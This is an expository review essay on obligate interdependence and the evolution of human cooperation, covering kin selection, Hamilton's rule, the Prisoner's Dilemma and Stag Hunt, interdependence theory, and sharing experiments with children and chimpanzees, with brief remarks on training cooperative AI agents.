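# Obligate interdependence and prosociality, in human evolution and in the training of AI agents

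## Cooperation, altruism and the games used to study them

Obligate interdependence is a relation in which what each individual obtains depends on what the others do or how they fare, and none can get enough to live on, or succeed, by acting alone. The interdependence hypothesis, one account of human evolution, traces human helpfulness to a time when people could no longer feed themselves without partners. It raises the more general question of whether creatures that must work together to live come to care about one another or only get good at working together. The question also applies to artificial agents, which engineers can train on tasks that no single agent could complete. Such training might make an agent helpful in general, even towards strangers and even when helping leaves it worse off, or it might produce little more than skill at the training tasks. Biologists, philosophers, game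 theorists and machine learning researchers all have terms for discussing this question, but they often use the same word in different senses.

### Who gains and who pays

Biologists sort social behaviour by its effect on two parties, the actor who performs it and the recipient whom it affects. The scheme goes back to William Hamilton's papers of 1964. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, fill its four cells like this:

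| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses here are changes in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves. West and colleagues count them over a whole lifetime and in absolute numbers. Suppose an action lets the actor leave 10 more offspring and lets each individual it deals with leave 20 more. The actor falls behind its neighbours, so some biologists call the action "weakly altruistic", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*. On West and colleagues' stricter count it is mutual benefit, because the actor still leaves more offspring than if it had done nothing. Biological altruism in this stricter sense is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproductive success and raises another's. Between creatures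 that depend on one another, much apparent sacrifice may not be altruism, since a partner whom the actor keeps alive today can make up the actor's loss by helping it next month.

"Cooperation" is a looser word. West and colleagues reserve it for behaviour that benefits a recipient and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants do not produce it because beetles benefit, so producing it is not cooperation. This definition covers all altruism and some mutually beneficial behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead defines cooperation as benefiting others at a cost to oneself, which fits a shared hunt poorly if both hunters get an immediate net benefit. Researchers who study animals often use the word for joint action, in which two or more individuals produce a result that none could produce alone.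 Animals can be excellent at joint action without ever helping each other in other situations, and *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* separates cooperation in this sense from prosocial behaviour, which it defines as voluntary behaviour that benefits another, whether or not it has a cost to the actor.

### Hamilton's rule

Altruism in the strict sense looks impossible at first, since selection ought to remove any gene that lowers its bearer's reproduction. Hamilton's answer was that relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that prompts its bearer to help relatives can spread through their offspring. Biologists call this process kin selection. A gene for helping spreads when

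rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the actor gives up, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that both carry copies of a gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings r is 1/2, for a grandparent and grandchild 1/4, for full cousins 1/8.

Take a kind of help that costs the actor one offspring and gives the recipient three. Between full siblings, rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and selection favours helping. Between cousins it is 3/8, and selection works against it; the help would have to be worth more than eight offspring to the cousin before it paid. Between strangers r is zero and no benefit is large enough. (Stakeholder theory addresses that last case with a rule of the same shape, sB > C, in which s is the actor's stake in the recipient.)

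*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. In groups of eight, the robots pushed food items to a white wall, and a robot that delivered an item either kept the credit or gave it to the other seven. Each robot was controlled by a small neural network whose 33 connection weights served as its genes. The experimenters combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (C/B) and ran 500 generations of selection in 20 separate populations for each combination. Sharing became common when r exceeded C/B, stayed rare when r was lower, and drifted at intermediate levels when the two were equal.

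The result is clean partly because the experimenters could set B and C themselves. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that nobody can measure these quantities directly in nature, and that real cooperation often involves several contributions whose effects do not simply add up. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, adds terms to the rule for such cases. The robots' benefits did add up, because a shared item was worth the same whatever the other robots did. But in work that needs a partner, one party's effort may be worth nothing until the other joins in.

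### The Prisoner's Dilemma and reciprocity

Plenty of help passes between individuals who are not kin. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of why that is hard to explain. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing the other's choice. With the numbers that Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, uses, a player's own payoffs are these:

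| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

Direct reciprocity is helping those who have helped you, where the prospect of return help makes up for what the helper gives up. Robert Trivers proposed it in 1971 to explain help between non-relatives, and it requires that the same individuals meet repeatedly and recognise one another. The best-known version is Tit-for-Tat, a strategy of cooperating at the first meeting and then copying whatever the partner did last time. Vampire bats are a possible natural case. A bat that goes without blood for more than a couple of days dies, and well-fed bats regurgitate blood for hungry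 group members, more readily for those that have recently fed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are few clear examples outside our own species. Trivers called the mechanism "reciprocal altruism", but West and colleagues rightly object that it is mutual benefit, because a helper that gets back more than it gave has not lost anything over its lifetime.

Skyrms calculates how repetition changes the payoffs. Suppose that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average, and that players have only two strategies. A "Trigger" player cooperates until the partner defects and never cooperates again, while a constant defector always defects. Two Trigger players earn 2 × 2.5 = 5 each. A constant defector who meets a Trigger player earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for an average total of 4.5, while the Trigger player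 averages 1.5. Two constant defectors earn 2.5 each. Each player now does best by matching the partner's strategy, so there is no longer a temptation to exploit a Trigger player, but each still has to guess which strategy the partner will use.

### The Stag Hunt

That guessing problem has its own game, named after a story of Rousseau's about deer hunters who might desert their posts when a hare runs past. Nobody can catch a stag alone. Anyone can catch a hare, whatever the others do. Skyrms gives the payoffs to each hunter as follows:

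| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag yields 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. Hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if 4p > 3, or p > 3/4. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects an average of 2 from hunting stag, and so does better hunting hare.

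If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither hunter gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are equilibria. This is the main difference from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate still does better to defect. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt stag does better to hunt stag too. Hunters may therefore fail to cooperate because they lack confidence in each other, not because their interests conflict. Hunting stag requires no kindness, since even a perfectly selfish hunter prefers 4 to 3, so successful joint hunting is weak evidence of concern for the partner.

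The confidence required in each partner rises quickly with the number of partners. If five partners must all turn up, and each decides independently, each must be about 94 percent reliable before the stag is worth hunting, because the chance that all five turn up is 0.94^5, or roughly 3/4. Hume noted this difficulty when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand can hardly do so.

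With these payoffs, in a large population that meets at random, stag hunting does better and spreads if more than 75 percent hunt stag. Below that threshold, hare hunting takes over. Skyrms reports that people in laboratory versions of the game most often choose stag in the first round, even though the high threshold seems to favor hare hunting. With repeated play and random matching, groups then settle on all stag or all hare, depending on how they began.

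Partner choice can improve those odds. Individuals select partners, usually by past behaviour, and can leave those who serve them badly rather than just withhold help, as a reciprocator would. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes a model he built with Robin Pemantle in which agents first meet at random, and each payoff raises the chance of returning to the partner who supplied it. Stag hunters learn to pair with stag hunters. If agents also occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than strategies, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters. When strategies change relatively fast, the group can end up hunting hare. Partner choice also gives individuals a selfish reason to be helpful, since a good reputation attracts good partners.

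### Function and motive

Kin selection, reciprocity and partner choice explain a behaviour's evolutionary function, which is the effect on fitness that made it spread. They do not specify its motive, which is whatever in the individual's mind produces it now. Biologists make the same distinction between ultimate explanations (why a behaviour evolved) and proximate ones (how it comes about in the individual). A father feeds his daughter because he wants her to eat, not because he has worked out that r is 1/2.

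Psychological altruism is defined by motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the usual philosophical view, on which a person acts altruistically when they act from an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being, meaning a desire they don't hold merely as a means to something else. For example, a hunter who carries water to an injured companion may want him well for his own sake, or only because she needs him for tomorrow's hunt. The act looks the same either way, but her motive is altruistic in the first case and instrumental in the second.

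Neither sort of altruism implies the other. A sterile worker ant gives up all reproduction for the colony, which is an extreme form of biological altruism, but it presumably has no thoughts about anyone's good. Human parents may care for their children for the children's own sake and increase their own fitness by doing so. Their motive is then altruistic, but their behaviour is not biologically altruistic. Evidence that helping a partner increases the helper's number of offspring therefore does not show that the helper's motive is selfish. Helpful behaviour does not prove a kind motive either, since people also behave well to protect their reputations or to stay out of prison.

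Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz complicate this picture by asking where a desire came from. Learning through reward can instil new desires, and some of these may be ultimate desires for another's good. Piccinini and Schulz count such a desire as altruistic even if the creature has it only because it brought rewards. They call this "non-classical" altruism, because the desire's origin is self-serving even though its object is not. Someone who thinks that the origin taints the motive will disagree, and experiments on behaviour alone are unlikely to settle the question. The same question arises for any system that reward has shaped, including artificial ones.

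### How artificial agents learn

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes for a given observation, or the probability of taking each of several actions. Each of Waibel and colleagues' robots had a neural network as its policy, which turned sensor readings into wheel speeds and a decision about sharing.

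Selection over generations shaped those robots, but engineers more often use reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the training program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to higher total reward become more likely. The designers decide what earns reward, which might be only the food an agent collects or might also include what a partner obtains. After training, the policy usually runs without any reward. Reward is therefore to a trained policy roughly what fitness is to an evolved behaviour. It helps explain how the policy arose, but it does not fix what the policy will do with an unfamiliar partner or a new task. An experimenter can measure whom a trained agent helps and what it gives up to do so, but it is much harder to determine whether the agent has anything like a desire.

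In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn. This can prevent them from learning to cooperate, as in the Stag Hunt. If two untrained agents choose at random, each finds its partner hunting stag half the time, so hunting stag earns an average reward of 2 and hunting hare earns 3. Both therefore learn to hunt hare more often, which makes stag an even worse choice for the other. The pair can miss the better outcome without either agent being hostile, or even selfish in any interesting sense.

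Language-model agents already have habits when they begin a joint task. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, much of it by people. A developer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to a program that describes a situation in words, lets the model write the next step (a message, a command or a move in a game), carries out that step and reports the result. The agent's habits come from human writing, which contains a great deal about sharing and fairness, and from any further training its developers gave it. If the agent then helps a partner, the joint task may not be the cause.

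## The ways in which outcomes can depend on a partner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's cooperation gives a player two more points, whatever the player does. In the Stag Hunt, a partner's choice to hunt stag gives a player four more points if the player also hunts stag, and none if the player hunts hares. Interdependence theory, from social psychology, offers a way to measure such differences. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley founded it with *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and worked out its mathematics in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). Kelley and five colleagues used it to catalogue common situations in *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003).

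### Splitting a payoff table

The method draws on analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides the variation in data among its sources. In a game with two players and two options each, a player's payoff can vary with the player's own choice (actor control), the partner's choice (partner control) or the particular combination of their choices (joint control). The older terms are reflexive control, fate control and behaviour control, respectively.

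With Skyrms's numbers, a hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for a hare. The average over the four cells is 2.5. Hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so the hunter's own choice moves the payoff 0.5 to either side of the overall average. The hunter averages 3.5 when the partner hunts stag and 1.5 when the partner hunts hare, so the partner's choice moves the payoff by 1. Adding these two effects together still misses every cell by 1, and that remainder is joint control:

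| Own choice / partner's choice | Average | Actor control | Partner control | Joint control | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag / stag | 2.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| Stag / hare | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hare / stag | 2.5 | +0.5 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Hare / hare | 2.5 | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | 3 |

Each effect contributes its square to the variance, so the total is 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. Partner control and joint control make up 2 of that 2.25, so 8/9 of the variance depends on the partner. *Functional Interdependence Theory* (Balliet, Tybur and Van Lange, 2017) calls this share the degree of interdependence. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three effects are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the share is 4/5.

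### The outside option

If the hares disappear, hunting hare yields 0, and a hunter who could always fall back on 3 must now find a partner or go hungry. Yet the share of the variance that depends on the partner falls. The payoff is 4 when both hunt stag and 0 in the other three cells, so each of the three effects equals 1 and the partner's share is 2/3.

It falls because the hunter's own choice also matters more now that hunting stag is the only way to eat. The calculation also gives equal weight to all four cells, including those a sensible hunter would avoid. If a hare were worth 4, as much as a share of a stag, nobody would need a partner, yet the effects would again be equal in size and the share still 2/3. The share is therefore the same for a hunter who would starve alone as for one who would live just as well alone.

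Those two hunters differ in what each can get without the partner. Thibaut and Kelley call the value of a person's best option outside the relationship the comparison level for alternatives. It is therefore the lowest outcome the person will accept before leaving. They distinguish it from the comparison level, the outcome a person has come to expect. Someone whose outcomes fall below the comparison level but above the comparison level for alternatives is dissatisfied but stays.

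Interdependence is obligate when an individual's outside option falls short of what the individual needs. Suppose a hunter needs 2 units of food a day to live. If the hunter can get 3 by hunting hares alone, joint hunting is facultative, but if hares provide only 1, it is obligate. The best outside option may also be another partner. A hunter who cannot live alone but has twenty willing companions depends obligately on having a companion, but hardly at all on any particular one.

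Having something to fall back on removes one reason to share, but it can also make sharing easier. Syme and Balliet (2024), in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, describe two cases in which such outside options seem to matter. Among Pimbwe villagers in Tanzania, where inequality is rising, wealthier people may hold back from sharing networks because they can live off their own stores in hard times. Wealthy Sidama farmers and herders in southwest Ethiopia, by contrast, keep up exchange with poorer people, perhaps because their hardy crops let them give without running down their stores.

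Losing the hares also removes the risk that defines the Stag Hunt, so strictly speaking the game is no longer a Stag Hunt. A hunter with no alternative gives up nothing by waiting for the stag, so it is worth going if there is any chance that the partner will turn up.

### Kinds of situation

Kelley and Thibaut identified four dimensions along which two-person situations differ in 1978, and the 2003 atlas added two more. Degree of dependence is the share calculated above. Mutuality of dependence is whether the two people depend on each other equally. Balliet, Tybur and Van Lange give the example of two foragers on the move, an injured man who needs a woman to carry his provisions and the woman, who needs nothing from him. In the theory, this one-sided dependence gives power to the person who depends less.

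The basis of dependence is the balance between partner control and joint control. When a man minds his sister's child while she digs up tubers for supper, they exchange benefits, and each has partner control over the other's outcome. When one person gathers wood and the other gathers tinder, they have joint control, because they need both to make a fire. All of the partner's influence in the Prisoner's Dilemma is partner control, while half of it in the Stag Hunt is joint control, because the partner's effort helps the hunter only when combined with the hunter's own.

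Conflict of interests is the degree to which one person's best outcome is the other's worst. When the game is symmetrical, the theory's index of correspondence is simply the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four cells. It runs from +1, where they always gain and lose together, to −1, where each gains only at the other's expense. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores −0.8. The Stag Hunt with hares worth 3 scores 0, and with worthless hares it scores +1, since the two hunters then eat together or go hungry together. The outside option that makes a partner dispensable is also what lets the hunters' interests come apart. (With a carcass on the ground they may still quarrel over how to divide it, but that is a different payoff table.)

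Kinship does not determine the degree of conflict either. Syme and Balliet cite the Gabbra, pastoralists who pass herds from father to son. A man needs wealth to marry, and each elder brother who marries takes part of the herd, so full brothers can be rivals despite a relatedness of 1/2.

The two later additions are time and information. What two people do today may change the options they have tomorrow, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They may also know a lot or very little about what the other wants and how their actions affect each other. Two people can face the same payoffs and fail to cooperate only because one misunderstands the situation.

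### From given payoffs to dispositions

People often consider more than their own immediate payoffs when they decide how to act. Kelley and Thibaut distinguish the given matrix, which contains each person's immediate self-interested payoffs, from the effective matrix, which contains the payoffs as the person sees them after considering things such as the partner's welfare, fairness or the future of the relationship. They call the change from the given matrix to the effective matrix the transformation of motivation.

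Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values a point for her partner at w times a point for herself. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w to her and defecting is worth 3. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases cooperating is better if w is greater than 1/2, so she no longer faces a dilemma, even though the given payoffs have not changed.

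Concern for the partner helps less in the Stag Hunt, where the problem is lack of confidence that the partner will hunt stag. With hares worth 3, the selfish hunter's threshold of 3/4 falls to 3/8 for one who values the partner's payoff as much as his own, because he also counts what the partner would lose if he left to hunt hare. But if the partner is certain to hunt hare, even a hunter with great concern for him does better to hunt hare too. A competitive person, who subtracts the partner's points from his own, never hunts stag, because doing so can leave him three points behind but never ahead.

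In this theory a social disposition is a stable habit of transformation. A prosocial person consistently gives substantial weight to other people's outcomes, across situations with different partners and payoffs. Psychologists call this weighting a person's social value orientation. A single act cannot establish it, because nearly any act fits some value of w, and some acts fit every value. If hares are worthless, for example, a selfish hunter and a devoted one both hunt stag, and an observer could not tell them apart even after watching them do so for a year. To estimate the weight, an observer has to see the same person in situations where helping the partner reduces their own payoff.

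The theory does not settle whether that weight reflects an ultimate desire for the partner's good.

### How people perceive their dependence

In ordinary life, people have to guess how their outcomes depend on a partner, whereas an experimenter can give them a payoff table. Balliet, Tybur and Van Lange propose that humans evolved psychological mechanisms for making such guesses from cues such as a partner's strength, posture and emotional expression. They argue that even rough guesses would have helped our ancestors predict and influence others and choose suitable partners. They point to simulations in which strategies that respond to changes in the payoffs outperform Tit-for-Tat, which ignores those changes. Syme and Balliet add, from later modelling, that the ability evolves only where interdependence varies enough for detecting it to bring a net benefit. These models make it plausible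 that the ability is useful, but they do not show that humans have a special mechanism for it, since ordinary learning might produce the same guesses.

*How Do People Think About Interdependence?* (Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) describes a questionnaire, the Situational Interdependence Scale, built to find out which differences people notice. The researchers wrote 242 statements covering the six dimensions, and ten scholars who knew the theory helped them cut these to 72. Then, in four rounds, about 1,200 Americans described a recent event involving someone else and rated how well the statements fitted it. The final scale has 30 statements on five dimensions: mutual dependence, power, conflict, future interdependence and information certainty. Ratings on it explained 24 percent of the variance in cooperation beyond what an existing general scheme for describing situations explained.

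The missing dimension is coordination, the scale's name for the basis of dependence. Statements meant to describe high coordination correlated positively with statements meant to describe low coordination, when the correlation should have been negative, and even the experts had trouble classifying them. People may respond to joint control without being able to put it into words, and Syme and Balliet still include coordination in their theory. But a questionnaire of this kind will not reliably distinguish work that needs joint action from an exchange of favours.

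In *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020) used a short form of the scale to sample everyday situations in the Netherlands. For a week, both partners in 139 couples received seven messages a day asking about the latest situation they had shared, and they gave 6,766 reports. In a second study, 284 people gave 7,248 reports about situations with anyone, from relatives to strangers. Most situations involved moderate mutual dependence, equal power and compatible interests. Participants rated conflict above the midpoint of the scale in only about 7 percent of reports in the first study and 9 percent in the second. Partners who described the same event agreed moderately about conflict (a correlation of 0.30) and power (0.27), but less about mutual dependence (0.15).

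Participants also rated how much each person's behaviour had benefited or harmed the other, and conflict predicted these ratings better than dependence did. In the second study, the standardised coefficients for people's own cooperation were −0.28 for conflict and 0.09 for mutual dependence. Among couples, the researchers could compare one partner's view of the situation with the other partner's report of how they behaved. The coefficients there were −0.13 and 0.03, and the second was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cooperation also fell more steeply with conflict when mutual dependence was high (−0.32) than when it was low (−0.23). Mutual dependence therefore seems to make conflict more damaging, though these are correlations and the interactions explained only about 1 percent of additional variance.

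None of this tests obligate interdependence. The short form measures mutual dependence with two statements about whether each person's actions affect the other. Neither statement is about what the person could have managed alone, so a couple choosing a film might score high on mutual dependence.

Participants had filled in their reports after the event, so a good or bad outcome could have affected how they saw the situation. The second study therefore included four laboratory games for real money, in which people rated the situation before learning the result. Besides the two familiar games, there was Chicken, in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but both do worst if neither gives way, and a Maximizing Difference game, in which the only reason not to cooperate is to finish ahead of the other player. The payoffs differed slightly from Skyrms's, so the Stag Hunt scores 0.2 here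 instead of 0.

| Game | Correspondence of payoffs | Perceived conflict (1–5) | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.8 | 3.23 | 56% |
| Chicken | 0.2 | 3.20 | 79% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.2 | 2.25 | 82% |
| Maximizing Difference | 0.8 | 2.12 | 89% |

Mutual dependence was objectively the same in all four games, and people rated it almost the same, so it cannot explain why cooperation ranged from 56 to 89 percent. People's ratings of conflict only partly matched the payoffs. Chicken and the Stag Hunt have the same index of conflict, but people saw far more conflict in Chicken, probably because a partner there can gain by exploiting them, while the main risk in the Stag Hunt is that a partner loses confidence.

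Columbus and colleagues also looked at how trust between the couples changed from one report to the next. A partner's cooperative behaviour predicted a larger gain in trust when conflict was high (0.11) than when it was low (0.04). It is sensible to give more weight to cooperation under high conflict when judging someone's disposition.

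## The interdependence hypothesis

The interdependence hypothesis concerns how the outside option changed in human prehistory. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) propose that our ancestors came to depend on partners for food, and that this dependence made people both skilled at working together and ready to help. Two rival theories start from altruism. According to one, people evolved in small bands where almost anyone they helped was a relative or could return the favour, and they still behave that way among strangers. According to the other, groups with more altruists did better than other groups, which then imitated their customs. Tomasello and colleagues start instead from work that benefits everyone who takes part, and try to explain how altruism developed from it.

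### From joint foraging to norms

Great apes other than humans find and eat almost all their food individually, even when they travel together, though the monkey hunts of some chimpanzee groups may be an exception. Tomasello and colleagues assume that our last common ancestor with chimpanzees also foraged individually. About two million years ago the climate became cooler and drier, open country expanded, and ground-living monkeys multiplied and probably competed with early humans for plant food. Humans may have responded by scavenging large carcasses, which took several people because other carnivores wanted the meat too. Later they hunted and gathered in small parties. At first they had other ways to get food and worked together because it brought a better return, but eventually they could not survive without working together.

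Once people depended on partners, each had an interest in how the others fared. If a hunter's partner breaks a spear, the hunter benefits from helping to mend it, and the partner has no reason to desert afterwards, because both still need the catch. Even with no joint task under way, the hunter also benefits from helping someone who may be needed next month, if the hunter's stake in that person is large enough (sB > C). Unlike reciprocity, this does not require the recipient to give anything up in return, because the helper gains when the recipient joins the next hunt, and so does the recipient.

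People could also choose their partners. Anyone who took more than their share of the carcass, or hung back while others took the risks, would have found fewer people willing to forage with them, a severe penalty where foraging alone means hunger. Over generations, partner choice would have favoured people who could eat peacefully beside others, coordinate well and help. The traits it favours depend on the task. If individuals helped each other mainly because they relied on each other's alarm calls, for example, selection would favour sharp eyes and loud voices.

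In the first step, parties were small, and the bond between partners lasted only as long as the trip. In the second step, populations grew and groups began to compete. People now had to work with members of their own society whom they barely knew, and it was harder to keep track of who shirked. Shared conventions made it easier to work with strangers, since someone who talked and fished with nets the same way probably grew up in the same society and knew what to do. Norms helped to limit shirking. Where one partner had been annoyed with another, everyone now expected everyone to meet a common standard, and people came to feel guilty when they broke it themselves. Institutions, with fixed roles and rights, followed. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) dates the first step to between about 2 million and 400,000 years ago and the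 start of the second to about 150,000 years ago.

This account predicts that people's concern for others extends from their current partners to possible partners and then to their whole society, but not to members of other groups, because they are competitors.

### The problems of living by the Stag Hunt

Tomasello and colleagues use the Stag Hunt as their model of early foraging. To live this way, hunters have to divide the catch so that nobody fights and everyone comes back next time. They have to give up their hares at the same moment. And if more hunters are present than the job needs, someone still has to do the dangerous part. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys face the same problems, but they deal with them differently:

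| Problem | Chimpanzees | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the spoils | Dominant animals take what they can, and others pester whoever holds the meat | People share without harassment, especially after joint work, and avoid those who hog |
| Coordinating | One animal goes and others follow, with no signals about the plan | People form a joint goal, communicate about it and understand both roles |
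| Free riding | No known punishment of free riders | People shun or punish free riders and guard their own reputations |

Most of the evidence for this table comes from experiments on young children and on captive or sanctuary chimpanzees. The researchers chose young children because they have had less time to absorb their society's norms.

### Dividing the food

In Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees*, pairs of chimpanzees could get food from a platform only if both pulled on a rope at once. When each animal had a pile of food in front of it, pairs often succeeded, according to Tomasello and colleagues. When the food was in a single pile in the middle, the dominant animal often took all of it, the subordinate lost interest, and cooperation broke down over the trials. Pairs that could feed side by side did much better, but Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello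 (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, prefer individual over collaborative strategies towards goals*, add that collaboration over a single pile broke down even in tolerant pairs.

Warneken, Lohse and colleagues (2011), in *Young Children Share the Spoils After Collaboration*, gave a similar task to 32 pairs of three-year-olds. Each pair had to pull both ends of a rope together to bring four gummy bears or four stickers within reach. In half the trials, two rewards lay in front of each child. In the other half, all four lay in the middle, behind one window. The adults waited outside the room. Children solved the task about equally often in both arrangements, and they divided the rewards two and two in 70 percent of successful trials. This was significantly more often than the 37.5 percent expected if each reward in the middle were equally likely to go to either child. A child protested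 aloud in only 11 of 138 trials.

A second experiment, with 48 more children, used only the middle position and a wider range of rewards, and had the same result. In eight of its 24 pairs, the children came from different preschool groups and did not know each other well. This made no detectable difference, though eight pairs is a small sample. In both experiments, about four-fifths of the sharing was passive, with one child taking two rewards and leaving two. The chimpanzees lacked this restraint, which is enough to keep a partner willing to pull next time.

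These children always worked together, so the experiments cannot show that joint work made them share. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, found that three-year-olds shared more equally after working together than after working side by side or getting the rewards without working. Chimpanzees seldom let a partner take food, and how they had obtained it made no difference.

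Other primatologists questioned the comparison. Frans de Waal, in Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash*, suggested that the apparatus may have confused the apes, who sat in separate rooms with the platform between them. He and a colleague had found that capuchin monkeys shared food after jointly pulling in a tray. John Mitani pointed out that the children received marbles and the chimpanzees received food. Hamann replied, in National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, that children in Warneken's experiments had shared both food and objects, and that the children in her own study were eager to keep their marbles when they had not collaborated. Her reply shows that the children wanted the marbles, but not whether chimpanzees would have shared something other than food.

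Hamann's reply also bears on whether joint work makes children generous in general. If the same children keep their marbles when they haven't worked together, their sharing is tied to the shared task. Warneken and colleagues note that in earlier studies, children dividing unearned rewards with an absent person did not usually choose equal shares until age six or seven. Two-year-olds do show some wider concern for others. In an experiment that Tomasello and colleagues cite, they more often chose to pull in food for themselves when doing so also fed a companion, whereas chimpanzees in comparable tests did not care whether the companion got any.

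### Chimpanzees that choose their partners

In many of these experiments the researchers chose the pairs. *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, a study that used a Stag Hunt task, points out that assigned pairs may fail because the animals do not get on rather than because they cannot cooperate. In *Ape duos and trios*, Suchak, Eppley and colleagues (2014) instead let a whole group of chimpanzees in a large outdoor enclosure choose their own partners. One or two animals had to remove a barrier while another pulled in a tray.

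According to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a study of parrots that summarises this work, 10 of the 11 chimpanzees took part successfully without specific training. They preferred to work with close kin and animals of similar rank. Dominant animals did not monopolise the apparatus, attempts to steal food were fairly rare, and competition declined as cooperation increased. A newly formed group of 15 did less well but still succeeded often.

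This is far better than the collapse that Melis and colleagues saw, and it suggests that free choice of partners can control much of the competition. But the food dropped directly in front of each participant, who could easily shield it from others. The set-up was therefore closer to the experiments with two piles, where chimpanzees had also done well. It did not test what chimpanzees with a free choice of partner would do with one pile in the middle.

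The role of tolerance is also less clear than it seemed in 2012. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that natural selection could act on differences in tolerance around food. They cite bonobos, which seemed both more tolerant than chimpanzees and better at obtaining food together. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023) repeated the bonobo experiment. Bonobos again cooperated more than chimpanzees when one animal could have monopolised the food, but the two species were about equally willing to feed side by side. Greater tolerance therefore may not explain why the bonobos cooperated more.

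### Working alone or together

If humans evolved to depend on joint work, they might have come to enjoy it for its own sake. Bullinger and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees do. Twelve chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda chose between two rooms. In one, the chimpanzee could pull in a platform alone. In the other, a familiar and tolerant partner was waiting, and the platform moved only if both pulled. The chooser got two pieces of banana in either room. In the joint room the partner also got two, so the chooser could feed another animal without giving up any food.

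The chimpanzees worked alone in 72 percent of trials. The rate was 77 percent when the platform carried bowls that they could exchange for banana, and 66 percent when it carried the banana itself, which is not reliably different from an even split. Then the researchers raised the payment for joint work to three pieces and left solo work at two. The same animals now chose the partner in 92 percent of trials. They could evidently work with their partners, and one extra piece of banana was enough to make them do it. (They may have been avoiding a shared meal instead of shared work, as Bullinger and colleagues acknowledge.)

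Tomasello and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011) that gave both species this kind of choice. In their summary, chimpanzees most often chose to act alone and children to collaborate. A later review, *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, reports that when a solo and a joint option were equally rewarding, chimpanzees chose each equally often, while children preferred the joint one. Together with the 66 percent for food, this suggests that chimpanzees have at most a mild preference for working alone. The finding that children prefer to work together is more dependable.

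Chimpanzees understand when they need help. *Chimpanzee cooperators* (Max Planck Society, 2006) describes an experiment in which they opened a door to let in a partner when a task required one, and left it shut when they could manage alone. Given a choice of two partners, they picked the better one.

### Giving up the hare

Tomasello and colleagues describe a Stag Hunt experiment in which each of two chimpanzees had some less preferred food, the "hare", which she would lose for good if she left it. Then a much better food appeared that they could get only together, so leaving the hare was a risk if the partner did not come. With a partner present, the chimpanzees went for the better food in 90 percent of trials. They did not first signal to the partner or check what the partner was doing, even when they only had to look around a barrier.

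This is a good bet with a partner who comes nine times out of ten, well above the 75 percent that Skyrms's payoffs require. Tomasello and colleagues also think the strategy makes sense for animals that live mainly on fruit and lose little when a monkey hunt fails. In their view, humans began to communicate about joint plans when the hare became too valuable to give up without knowing whether a partner would come.

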